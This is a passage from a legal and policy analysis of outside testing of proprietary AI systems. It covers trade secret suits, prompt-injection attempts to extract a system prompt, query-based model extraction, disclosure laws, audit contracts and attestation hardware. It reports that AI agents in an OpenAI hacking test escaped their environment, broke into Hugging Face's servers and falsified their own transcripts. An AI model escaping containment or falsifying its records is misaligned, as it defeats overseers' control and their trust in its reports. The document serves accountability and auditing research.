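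A recent ruling helps defendants. In *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held that, under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the owner must prove that others could not readily work out the alleged secrets by proper means. The trial judge had told the jury that the defendant had the burden of proof on this question. An owner who sues a tester under the Act in that circuit must therefore prove that lawful study of the product would not readily have revealed the same information.

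*OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical* could have shown how these rules apply to chatbots. OpenEvidence runs an AI service that answers doctors' questions. In February 2025 it sued Pathway, a Canadian competitor, and Pathway's chief medical officer, Louis Mullie. OpenEvidence alleged that they had used stolen credentials and dozens of "prompt injection" attacks (inputs written to override a model's instructions) to obtain the system prompt, the hidden text that tells the model how to behave. It sued for trade secret theft, computer fraud, circumvention, breach of contract and unfair competition.

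Pathway replied that the core allegations concerned a single 15-minute chat, in which the chatbot had refused to reveal anything. It said Mullie had used his real name and had entered an invalid American provider number because Canadian doctors do not have one. Pathway also argued that OpenEvidence had not identified what was secret in its prompt, and that a failed attempt is not misappropriation. The last argument is a good defense to a claim for damages, but the Act also lets courts issue injunctions against threatened misappropriation.

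The court never ruled on these arguments. Another competitor, Doximity, bought Pathway, and OpenEvidence dropped the suit in October 2025 to pursue its allegations in a separate case against Doximity (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). In that case, Doximity's side argued that information wasn't secret if anyone could get it by asking the chatbot. OpenEvidence then removed its trade secret and copyright claims, according to Steptoe, but its contract claims survived a motion to dismiss. The companies settled in October 2026 (Hughes, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, 2026).

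Perko takes the Pathway suit as a sign that courts may treat prompt injection as improper means. That seems too strong, since a complaint shows only what one company was willing to allege. The contract claims survived, which is better evidence of where testers are vulnerable. A tester who wants to know whether a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice can avoid much of the trade secret risk by not trying to extract its system prompt.

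### Copying a model through queries

Developers have a serious reason to restrict queries, since a rival can train a new model to imitate the answers. In a third suit, OpenEvidence accused Veracity Health of doing this with over 600 carefully chosen questions. It sued for breach of contract, false advertising and unfair competition, but not for theft of trade secrets. Steptoe suggests this may be because anyone can observe a model's answers. The parties settled in October 2025.

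Queries can also expose a model's internals. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the whole final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20 in queries. They used features that let customers adjust and read the probabilities of particular words. In response, OpenAI and Google changed their services to protect the weights without limiting how many ordinary questions customers could ask.

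Rate limits make copying slower and more expensive, but a determined copier can spread the work over many accounts. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. An honest tester with one account is fully bound by the same limits. Steptoe also recommends limits on "near-duplicate queries", which would block paired tests because the two applications in a pair are near-duplicates by design.

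The purpose and pattern of the questions distinguish testers from copiers better than the number of queries does. Copying usually needs varied questions and full answers, while a fairness test needs similar questions and often only a score. The number of queries can mislead, because the 400-pair test described above takes 800 queries before any repeats, more than a 600-question copying campaign.

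Identity checks work better when they apply to the tester rather than to the invented applicants. A company could verify that an account belongs to a university researcher, raise its query limit and let it submit invented applicants. But the researcher would lose anonymity, and the company could recognise the test and give that account unusually good answers. So some tests still need ordinary accounts, at least to check the results from verified ones.

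### Safe harbors for good-faith research

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies make two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. To stop companies from favouring friendly researchers, the paper suggests that universities or other independent bodies choose who qualifies, or that researchers have an independent route of appeal.

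The two promises depend on each other, because immunity from suit is of little use to a researcher with no account. In the copyright proceeding, the Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Letter Class 4 HPC and Joint Academic Researchers* (2024) cited the many signatures on an open letter on the subject as evidence that legal uncertainty was likely to deter research. The signatures show that the worry is widespread but do not measure how many tests researchers abandoned.

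Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its promise not to sue security researchers to cover academic research on model safety. In August 2024, Anthropic began offering up to $15,000, at first by invitation only, for methods that defeat its models' safeguards across many topics. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programs for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbor for AI research that companies can adopt. Each promise binds only the company that makes it, so a vendor that builds hiring software on another company's model could still sue a tester whom the model's developer had promised not to sue.

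Legislators have mostly protected people other than outside testers. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, shields certain employees of leading AI developers who report serious dangers, but gives no immunity to outsiders who query a model. In November 2025, the British government proposed letting testers it approves check whether models can generate child sexual abuse images, because producing such images is otherwise a crime, even in a test. The proposal would cover only that kind of test.

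### What outside testing cannot establish

The system that an outsider tests may differ from the one that made the decision a person wants to challenge. An employer may use an older version, set its own cut-off, add instructions that the public version lacks, or feed in data that the tester never sees, such as a recruiter's notes. If a paired test of the public version finds bias in November, a candidate rejected in March still has to show that the system the employer used then had the same fault.

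Finding that the public version treats both groups equally is just as weak as evidence, because the employer's settings might still disadvantage one of them. Testers can reduce this uncertainty by recording the date, the version name and every input, and by applying through the employer's own website instead of the vendor's demonstration page. Even then, they may see only a rejection and be unable to tell whether it came from the software or a recruiter.

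Outsiders cannot query some systems. A defendant cannot submit made-up profiles to a risk-scoring tool that only court staff can use, and a borrower cannot run a bank's internal credit model. An outsider testing such a system must start with whatever its owner or the agency using it has published.

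## Information that companies must publish

Some laws require companies to publish a description of an AI system, or the results of a test, while the system stays secret. A tester can read these documents without an account, a lawsuit or a confidentiality agreement. Competitors can read them too, so legislators require little detail or let the company black out parts of the text.

Three American laws show how much the design of a disclosure rule matters. California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) covers training data, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) covers the safety practices of companies that build the most powerful models, and New York City's Local Law 144 covers the results of hiring tools.

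| | AB 2013 | SB 53 | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who publishes | Developers of generative AI that Californians can use | Developers of the most powerful models, with extra duties for the largest companies | Employers that use automated hiring tools in the city |
| What they publish | A summary of the training data | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | Selection rates and ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity |
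| How the law protects secrets | It asks only for a "high-level" summary | It lets the developer redact | It asks only for aggregate results |
| Best use for a tester | Deciding what to test for | Comparing a developer's conduct with its promises | Spotting unequal outcomes |

None of the three gives an affected party the reasons for a particular decision, as the European Union's right to an explanation is meant to do.

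### Summaries of training data

California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics that companies must disclose about their training data, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their size, the dates of collection, any cleaning, and whether the data contain personal information or copyrighted work. The law applies to systems released since January 2022. It exempts systems used solely for security or for flying aircraft, and defense systems available only to federal agencies.

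A tester could use the collection dates to check for leaked test questions. If a developer stopped collecting data before anyone wrote a test, the model cannot have memorized the answers. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), AI researchers who support the law argued in a court filing that undisclosed training data can conceal leaked test questions, personal information and illegal material.

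The summaries that companies have posted are often too coarse for such a check. OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad sources, such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data, and gives a starting date of around 2018. An illustrator cannot tell from such a summary whether a model was trained on one of her drawings, and Popular AI points out that the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

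Sokhansanj (2026) reports in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both posted summaries by January 2026. This does not show that leading companies publish enough. The statute does not say how detailed a "high-level summary" must be, and at that time the attorney general had neither issued guidance nor brought a case. The statute also has no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through California's general law against unfair competition. AB 2013 covers only generative AI, so it would not have helped the Houston teachers, whose scores came from a statistical program.

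### Safety documents with redactions

SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, defined by the computing power used in training. When they release a new model, they must publish a report on its intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarize their risk assessments for each model. The law firm ZwillGen notes that these larger developers must disclose whether third-party evaluators took part, and that a "system card", the safety report many companies already issue with a model, can satisfy the duty.

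The redaction rules have three parts:

1. A developer may remove text only where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law.
2. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for removing it allows.
3. It must keep the unredacted material for five years.

*California's SB 53* (Glassman) summarizes the duties to explain and to retain. The qualification on the duty to explain weakens it, because a developer can say that a fuller explanation would reveal the secret.

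The developer also decides which redactions are "necessary", and nobody has to approve them before publication. If a company removes the details of a biological weapons risk test from its report and cites trade secrets, readers can't tell whether it removed a valuable testing method or an embarrassing score. They can partly check the claim by looking at what competitors publish. If several competitors report the same kind of result, it is harder to believe that the result is a secret worth protecting. A full check requires someone with the power to demand the original, and the five-year rule matters because it makes the developer keep that original.

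Incident reports are even less accessible. Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the office and the attorney general may share these reports with other parts of government, but must first consider the risk to the developer's trade secrets. Sokhansanj adds that the state's public reports omit trade secrets. An outside evaluator may therefore learn that an incident occurred without learning enough to test whether another model has the same fault.

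There is little evidence on whether companies comply with SB 53. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a document titled as its frontier framework on December 30, 2025, two days before the law took effect, and cited the same document as its AB 2013 disclosure. Outsiders can easily verify that a company published a framework on time, but it is much harder for them to establish whether the company follows it or redacts only what it must.

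### Published results of hiring audits

New York City's law requires employers to publish numbers rather than descriptions. An employer may not use an automated tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, the summary gives the selection rate and the "impact ratio", which is that group's rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool produces scores instead of selections, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median.

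These figures reveal nothing about the tool's code or weights, so there is little need for a redaction rule. A tester can compare them with the four-fifths threshold and use the published numbers of applicants to calculate how much of a gap could be due to chance. But the law sets no minimum ratio, and it does not require ratios for age or disability. An employer may also rely on an audit that pooled several employers' records, in which case the ratio may not describe its own hiring.

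Compliance appears to be poor. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required postings from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the tools. An outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the law, because some employers may not use such tools and the law leaves each employer to decide whether its tool "substantially" assists a decision.

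The city has not filled that gap. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency that enforces the law. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

Employers also have an incentive not to publish. The fine for not publishing is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, while a published ratio of 0.60 could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit. This incentive is strongest for employers with the worst results, so the published ratios probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

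### The constitutional challenge to AB 2013

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025. It posted a limited summary the next day, but argued that the state might demand more. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked the court to block enforcement against the company while the case continued, on three grounds.

xAI's first argument relied on the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. The company argued that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets that would lose all their value if published, and that California offers no payment for them.

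This argument rests on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.*, a 1984 decision of the US Supreme Court. Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data in order to sell its pesticides. Federal law let the agency publish some of the data and use them when it considered rivals' applications. The Court held that the Takings Clause protects trade secrets, but that the outcome depended on what secrecy Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted each set of data:

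| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then said | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No promise of secrecy | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | A promise to protect data marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| After September 1978 | Clear notice of how the agency could use and disclose the data | No |

On this reasoning, xAI's claim is stronger for its older models. The company says it began investing in its datasets in early 2023, about a year before a legislator introduced AB 2013. It released Grok-1 and Grok-2 before the governor signed the bill in September 2024, but released Grok-3 and Grok-4 afterward, when it knew the law would require disclosure. Sokhansanj agrees that the law's retroactive reach could help a takings claim.

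xAI also made a broader argument that would avoid this problem. It said that forced publication destroys the owner's right to exclude others, and so is a taking "per se", whatever the owner expected. If courts accept that, advance notice will not protect a disclosure law, and a state will have to pay whenever it compels a company to publish a genuine trade secret.

In a footnote that favors testers, however, the *Monsanto* Court explained that a company's lost profits are not a taking of a trade secret if sales fall because disclosure reveals a product's harmful side effects. Only the loss of a competitive advantage can be a taking. A law that requires a company to publish its error rates is therefore less vulnerable to a takings challenge than one that requires it to name its data suppliers.

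xAI's second ground was free speech. It argued that AB 2013 compels a company to speak about particular subjects, and exempts security and defense systems because the state favors their purposes. Courts should therefore apply strict scrutiny, which would require California to show a compelling interest and a closely tailored law. The company added that consumers care how well a model performs, and that test results tell them more than a list of datasets. Many testers would agree about the value of test results, but those results do not show whether the test questions were in the training data.

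Third, xAI argued that the statute was vague. The statute does not define "dataset", and xAI said it could not know whether a summary should be "100 words or 100 pages".

### Why the court refused an injunction

Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's motion for a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026. According to the trade publication PPC Land (2026), he accepted that xAI had standing to sue because it had complied only in part and the state would not rule out enforcement. But the injunction also required a likelihood of success, which he did not find on any of the three claims.

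The property claim failed because xAI had not said what its secrets were. It described how AI companies in general compete over data and conceded that many use overlapping datasets, but it did not allege that its own were unique, unusually large or small, or cleaned in a distinctive way. The judge accepted that datasets could "hypothetically" be trade secrets, but found that the company's "generalized, abstract pleading" had "inhibited a determination in their favor" (quoted in Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026).

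Describing a secret in a public complaint can destroy it, but courts can accept the sensitive details under seal, so an owner must still identify the secret. xAI's suit against OpenAI had run into a similar problem. The ruling gives testers a reason to ask an owner which specific fact is secret and how a competitor would use it.

xAI's arguments also pulled against each other. If nobody can tell how much detail AB 2013 demands, it is hard to show that the law demands trade secrets. And if the summary that xAI had already posted is enough, the company can comply without losing anything, since it says that the summary reveals none.

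xAI's speech claim came closer to succeeding. The judge treated the summaries as commercial speech, because they help people choose between products, and applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a state to show that its law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. According to PPC Land, he thought it "strained credulity" to say that no consumer could use information about training data. But he found the record too thin to settle whether California had asked for more than it needed. xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, but not a likelihood. In response to the vagueness claim, he noted that the company had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty.

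xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. California replied that the law asks only for general descriptions and that xAI still had not identified a secret it would have to publish. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends speakers against the government, took California's side. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes its argument that courts should review laws requiring accurate product information under a relaxed standard.

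The appeals court heard argument on November 18, 2026. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI, and the duty to publish remains in force. Judge Bernal has paused the rest of the case in the meantime.

If xAI wins on its property claim, SB 53 would be fairly safe, because it lets developers redact their trade secrets. A win on the speech claim could threaten both laws, since a company can object to compelled statements even when they contain no secrets.

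### Colorado's AI law

xAI has challenged Colorado too. On April 9, 2026, it sued the state's attorney general, Philip Weiser, to block the Colorado AI Act on constitutional grounds, according to an editor's note to Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*. The legislature had passed the Act in 2024 and later postponed its start to June 30, 2026, so xAI sued before any company had to comply.

As passed in 2024, the Act covered systems that make or substantially influence important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and housing. Developers and the businesses using their systems had to publish statements about the systems and how they managed the risk of discrimination. The Act did not require anyone to disclose a trade secret, but a business that withheld information from a consumer as a trade secret had to say so and give its basis. The trade secret exception makes a takings claim against the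 Act much harder than one against AB 2013. The duty to give a basis also gives an affected party something to contest if that basis is weak.

### Error rates as a trigger for further disclosure

Cofone and Strandburg propose that each company first publish how its decisions are distributed across groups, along with an "error profile" showing how often the system makes each kind of mistake for each group. A marked disparity would create a rebuttable presumption in favor of further disclosure, so the company would have to disclose more unless it could justify the disparity.

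They call a decision "positive" if it benefits the person. A false positive is an undeserved benefit, and a false negative is an undeserved refusal. (Writing about crime prediction often uses the words the other way round, with "positive" meaning that the tool flagged someone as dangerous.)

Suppose a hiring tool screens 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and a careful expert review finds that 600 in each group are qualified.

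| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants rejected (false negatives) | 60 of 600 (10%) | 120 of 600 (20%) |
| Unqualified applicants advanced (false positives) | 100 of 400 (25%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| All errors | 160 of 1,000 (16%) | 160 of 1,000 (16%) |
| All applicants advanced | 640 of 1,000 (64%) | 520 of 1,000 (52%) |

The overall error rate is the same for both groups. The impact ratio that New York requires would be 0.81 (0.52 / 0.64), just above four-fifths. Yet the tool rejects qualified people from Group B twice as often as those from Group A. The difference of 10 percentage points has a 95 percent interval of about 6 to 14 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Similarly, COMPAS, the risk score in the *Loomis* case, had close overall error rates for Black and white defendants, but it more often wrongly predicted that Black defendants would reoffend.

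Under the proposal, the employer would now have to explain the tool's error rates. It might say that it accepts rejecting some qualified people because interviews are expensive and it has plenty of good candidates. That could justify a high rate of false negatives overall, but not a rate twice as high for Group B. The employer might do better by showing that it had little data on Group B and that collecting more would be expensive. If no explanation is adequate, it would have to disclose more, perhaps starting with the sources of its training data and how it tested the tool.

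The error profile also helps in judging a claim to secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg argue that the case for trade secrecy is strongest when a system is very accurate, because it probably reflects real investment and competitors would want to copy it. There is almost no case for protecting a system that is often wrong for everyone, since society gains little by rewarding people for building it. Systems in between are the hardest to judge, and disparities between groups matter most for them.

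The proposal depends on knowing the right answers, but an employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. Cofone and Strandburg suggest reviewing a sample of cases more intensively or using the data on which the developer tested the system. They would treat a company's failure to produce any error profile as a warning, and would let unequal outcomes trigger the presumption when nobody can measure the errors. These are sensible substitutes, but the company would usually do the measuring. If its reviewers share the tool's bias, they will mark qualified applicants whom the tool rejected as unqualified, and the table will not count them as false negatives.

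Equal error profiles are therefore weaker evidence of fairness than Cofone and Strandburg suggest. They call it reasonable to infer that a system with equal profiles is unbiased. Unequal profiles can also mislead, because even a score that means the same thing for everyone will usually produce different error rates if the share of qualified people differs between groups. The presumption therefore has to be rebuttable, and a legislature would still have to decide how large a disparity should trigger it.

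Companies could give some of the further information to an oversight body instead of the public, and that body would use the published error rates to identify the systems that need a closer look.

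## Testing under an agreement with the developer

An agreement with the developer can give a third-party evaluator access to the version in actual use, settings the public never sees, and the inside of the model, none of which outside tests provide. But the developer can refuse to sign and often controls the terms, so an evaluator needs to know which terms could make the results worthless.

Developers have reasons to agree to outside testing. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for companies that build the most capable models, writes that outside assessments can build confidence in safety claims, make the methods more independent and add expertise. Brundage and colleagues add that a good audit can help a company win government customers and help insurers price its risks. But the Forum's report covers assessments "where appropriate", which leaves each developer to decide when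 an assessment is appropriate.

### What the evaluator may examine

If an audit's scope is too narrow, its result can be true but misleading. A company may run many versions of a model, and an audit that clears the public chatbot doesn't show that an internal version with fewer safeguards is safe. Brundage and colleagues therefore want evaluators to be free to widen the scope when they find something unexpected. A company will resist an open-ended commitment, but the two sides can agree on a procedure in advance, such as allowing a fixed number of extra questions.

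The contract should specify the hidden instructions, filters, tools and cut-offs around the model as well as the version name, because they can change the model's behavior even when the weights stay the same. If the company alters any of them, the evaluator's findings may no longer apply, so the contract should also require notice of changes and a chance to retest.

The level of access is partly negotiable. Goyal and colleagues point out that an evaluator who cannot see a model's internals can ask for more data or computing power instead, though this works only for some faults. Query limits need particular care. For example, 5,000 queries would be too few to test for a 2-point gap between selection rates near 50 percent, even if the other terms were generous.

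The evaluator should choose the test questions, and the developer should not see them beforehand. In *Ensuring Mutual Privacy Is Necessary for Effective External Evaluation of Proprietary AI Systems*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) explain that the developer wants to hide the model from the evaluator, while the evaluator wants to hide the test from the developer. They argue that current arrangements do too little to keep the test private. The evaluator can reassure the developer by writing down, before testing starts, what it will measure and what result would count as a failure, so that neither side can change the threshold after seeing the results.

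Companies also care where the tests run. OpenAI said it would review its approach to test environments after a misconfigured one let its models reach the public internet during outside cybersecurity evaluations. Running the tests on the company's premises reduces the risk of a leak, but it lets the company control the evaluator's hours and equipment.

### Payment and the right to publish

If an evaluator finds a serious fault but cannot disclose it, only the company benefits. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about their safety practices, published OpenAI's answers about its terms for testing before a model's release. Results were under a nondisclosure agreement or needed OpenAI's prior approval. Evaluators could publish independently after OpenAI had reviewed and possibly redacted the text. OpenAI had the final say over what appeared in its own system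 cards, though it showed evaluators its summaries of their work before release. OpenAI has since published more about its confidentiality and publication terms, so readers can judge how freely an evaluator could speak, which they cannot do when the contract is secret.

A confidentiality clause should protect the company's secrets without restricting publication of the findings. It should limit redaction to a short list of permitted grounds, set a deadline for the company's review, and require a visible mark wherever the company removes something. The evaluator should also keep the right to state whether a redaction affects the conclusions. A company has a fair claim to check a draft for errors and for facts that would help a competitor, but not to remove an error rate because it is embarrassing. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from a Canadian federal department,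 makes transparency the default and asks evaluators to disclose enough for others to judge the quality of a test and, where feasible, repeat it.

A contract can forbid a fee that depends on the result, but the evaluator may still feel pressure to please the developer in order to be hired again. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that the leading companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, organizing the first contributions. Evaluators would then not depend on one company for payment, but they would still depend on the industry, so someone outside it would need to choose them.

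A contract can also protect an evaluator from retaliation. Besides making the safe-harbor promises not to sue evaluators or suspend their accounts, the company can agree not to end a test early because the first results look bad. Guaranteeing that the company will invite the same evaluator again is much harder.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI hacking test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI asked two outside organizations to examine the agents' behavior: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. OpenAI (2026) said the two would publish the terms of their engagement along with their findings. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out those terms.

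| Term | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| People and time | Three researchers at OpenAI's offices; two days planned, six in the end |
| Scope | Seven questions about events between June 26 and July 13 |
| Outside the scope | How training produced the behavior, whether it fit a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation worked |
| Main model | No queries to the internal model behind about 95 percent of the agents |
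| Data | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, supplied by OpenAI; no direct access to its systems |
| Payment | None, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |
| Publication | The investigators could describe the scope and terms; OpenAI could redact any other non-public information |

Six of the seven questions resembled those METR had proposed in an earlier post on how to investigate such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the behavior.

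The investigators could not rerun the internal model under different conditions to see what changed its behavior. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the breach, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The security concern was serious, since the model had just broken into another company. OpenAI said that many of its redactions protected intellectual property. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, although the private report contained more than a hundred, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. It also removed details of how it had trained and used the model.

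The time limit mattered more than it first seemed. During the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. To find out how much was missing, they drew 100 random messages from the message board the agents had used to coordinate and tried to trace each one to a transcript. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the investigators could match only three of those to the agent that wrote them. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30 percent of the activity.

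OpenAI had earlier said that assembling the complete data would take substantial extra time. It now invited the investigators back and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, partly overlapping with the first set, which it had selected with a simple search. The agents in the combined set accounted for well over 95 percent of the activity on the main message board. The investigators learned only on this third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. A report written after the planned two days would probably have missed this. When a company chooses the records, other evaluators can run the same check by taking a random sample from one source and seeing whether the other contains the matching entries.

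Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5 percent of the agents under investigation. The reading agents made errors, and METR could not rule out that they had presented a misleading picture. An evaluator who expects this much data should negotiate for analysis tools that were not involved in the events.

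The redaction clause was broad, but the investigators added a useful safeguard by stating on the report's first page that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. Readers therefore have the investigators' word on whether the deletions matter, though they can't see what was deleted. OpenAI also commented on several rounds of drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

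METR relies on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators wrote that they were "consciously aware" that a harsh experience might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. This affected their judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. No contract clause could have removed that worry, because OpenAI had no duty to invite anyone.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the work "an independent investigation". The investigators reached their own conclusions and took no fee, and OpenAI gave them more access when they showed that the data were incomplete. But OpenAI also set the dates, chose the first transcripts and could delete facts. The METR report also does not confirm OpenAI's account of the breach, which the investigators did not see before publication and had no mandate to check.

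### Standard levels of assurance

OpenAI and the investigators had to work out these terms during a crisis. Brundage and colleagues would replace such one-off agreements with their four levels of assurance, so that readers can judge from an audit's label how far to trust it.

| Level | Time | Typical access | Estimated cost | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
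| 2. Moderate | Months | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, safety documents, staff interviews | About $1 million or more | Hidden systems and sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years | White-box access to all models, power to examine any process | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring or the hardware |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Hardware inspection, unannounced visits, several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that nobody has yet thought of |

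The costs are loose guesses, and the METR investigation suggests that the lowest one could be too small. It used about $400,000 of computing in six days, before counting anyone's salary. (Few audits will involve a thousand transcripts of that length.)

The paper recommends the first level for all developers of leading models and the second, as a near-term goal, for the most advanced. It expected the second to become practical by mid-2026, the third possibly in early 2027 and the fourth possibly in late 2027, if investment began soon. Several of its authors work for organizations that evaluate AI systems, so they have an interest in more auditing. That is a reason to question how much auditing they recommend, but not their list of what each level can miss, since the list makes their own product look weaker.

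The paper suggests protecting secrets with an arrangement used in company mergers, where a "clean team" studies a rival's confidential files in a closed room and takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. A few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive material on site, using devices that the company supplies and monitors. The whole team would have a duty of confidentiality and be liable for breaches. The company's board, and sometimes a regulator, would receive the full report, and the public might receive a summary.

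The paper also proposes that an independent mediator quickly settle disputes when a company refuses access. If the company still withholds something without good reason, the auditor should treat the refusal as evidence against it, which is called drawing an adverse inference. Financial auditors already have rules for qualifying their opinions when a client limits their work. A similar rule would give AI auditors some leverage without going to court, provided that customers or insurers read the opinion and care about it.

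Companies had adopted little of this when the paper appeared in January 2026. Most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, and even those with more access usually ran only one test. The authors count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest level. OpenAI and Anthropic had also tested each other's models. The AI Evaluator Forum had produced a first standard, AEF-1, which evaluators can write into their contracts. It requires them to disclose financial ties and prohibits payment that depends on the findings.

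### What a public buyer can demand

Evaluators usually have to ask for access as a favor, but a government agency can make it a condition of buying the system. The agency has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. If the Houston school district had made independent replication of its teachers' scores a condition of the purchase, it could have checked the scores before anyone's job depended on them.

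Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments put audit requirements into procurement, with the strictest rules for fields such as health and defense. For an ordinary scoring or screening tool, the most useful clauses would be these:

1. The agency, or an evaluator it chooses, may test the system with the agency's own settings before accepting it and after every significant update.
2. The evaluator chooses the inputs, and any limit on queries is high enough for the planned test.
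3. The vendor lists at signing which items it considers trade secrets and explains how a competitor could use each one.
4. The agency may publish error rates and outcomes for each group.
5. An affected party's expert may examine the system under a confidentiality agreement.
6. The vendor obtains the same rights from any company whose model it builds on.
7. The agency may withhold payment or end the contract if the vendor blocks a test.

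The duty to pass rights down the supply chain is easy to forget. A vendor that rents its model from a larger developer cannot grant access it does not have, and it may learn of model changes only after its customers do.

Amsterdam's standard clauses for buying algorithmic systems address secrecy by separating the explanation that residents should receive from technical details such as source code. The vendor may have to show the city those details for an audit, but without making them public. A large vendor may still refuse to change its terms for a small agency, or withdraw, as Diebold did in North Carolina. Vendors find it harder to refuse when agencies adopt the same clauses together.

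### Sealed hardware and fixed versions

Contracts protect a secret by punishing whoever leaks it. Some technical methods instead let an evaluator run a test without ever holding the secret. The most practical is a trusted execution environment, a sealed area inside a computer chip. The chip encrypts the area's memory, so even the owner of the machine cannot read what is inside. A test could work as follows:

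1. The developer loads the encrypted model, and the evaluator loads the encrypted test questions.
2. The chip computes a fingerprint, or hash, of the software and settings in the sealed area. Changing any of them would change the fingerprint.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint, together with a new random number from the evaluator, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
4. The evaluator checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the expected one. The random number shows that the developer is not replaying an old report.
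5. The test runs, and only the results that both sides agreed on leave the sealed area.

The signing and checking are called remote attestation. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes using it when a public agency scores grant applications with a language model. Each decision would come with a signed record containing the result, along with fingerprints of the original application, the text the model read, and the model and scoring rules. An appeals body could then confirm that the agency had used the declared model and had not altered the application or the score. As Bicakci acknowledges, this does not show that the score was fair, because a biased model would produce equally valid records.

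A sealed environment requires both sides to trust the chip's manufacturer, and it does not protect results once they leave. An evaluator who could run any analysis might request results that reveal the weights piece by piece, so the contract must still list the permitted outputs. Brundage and colleagues report that the software group OpenMined has tried a sealed environment with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, on Nvidia chips, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

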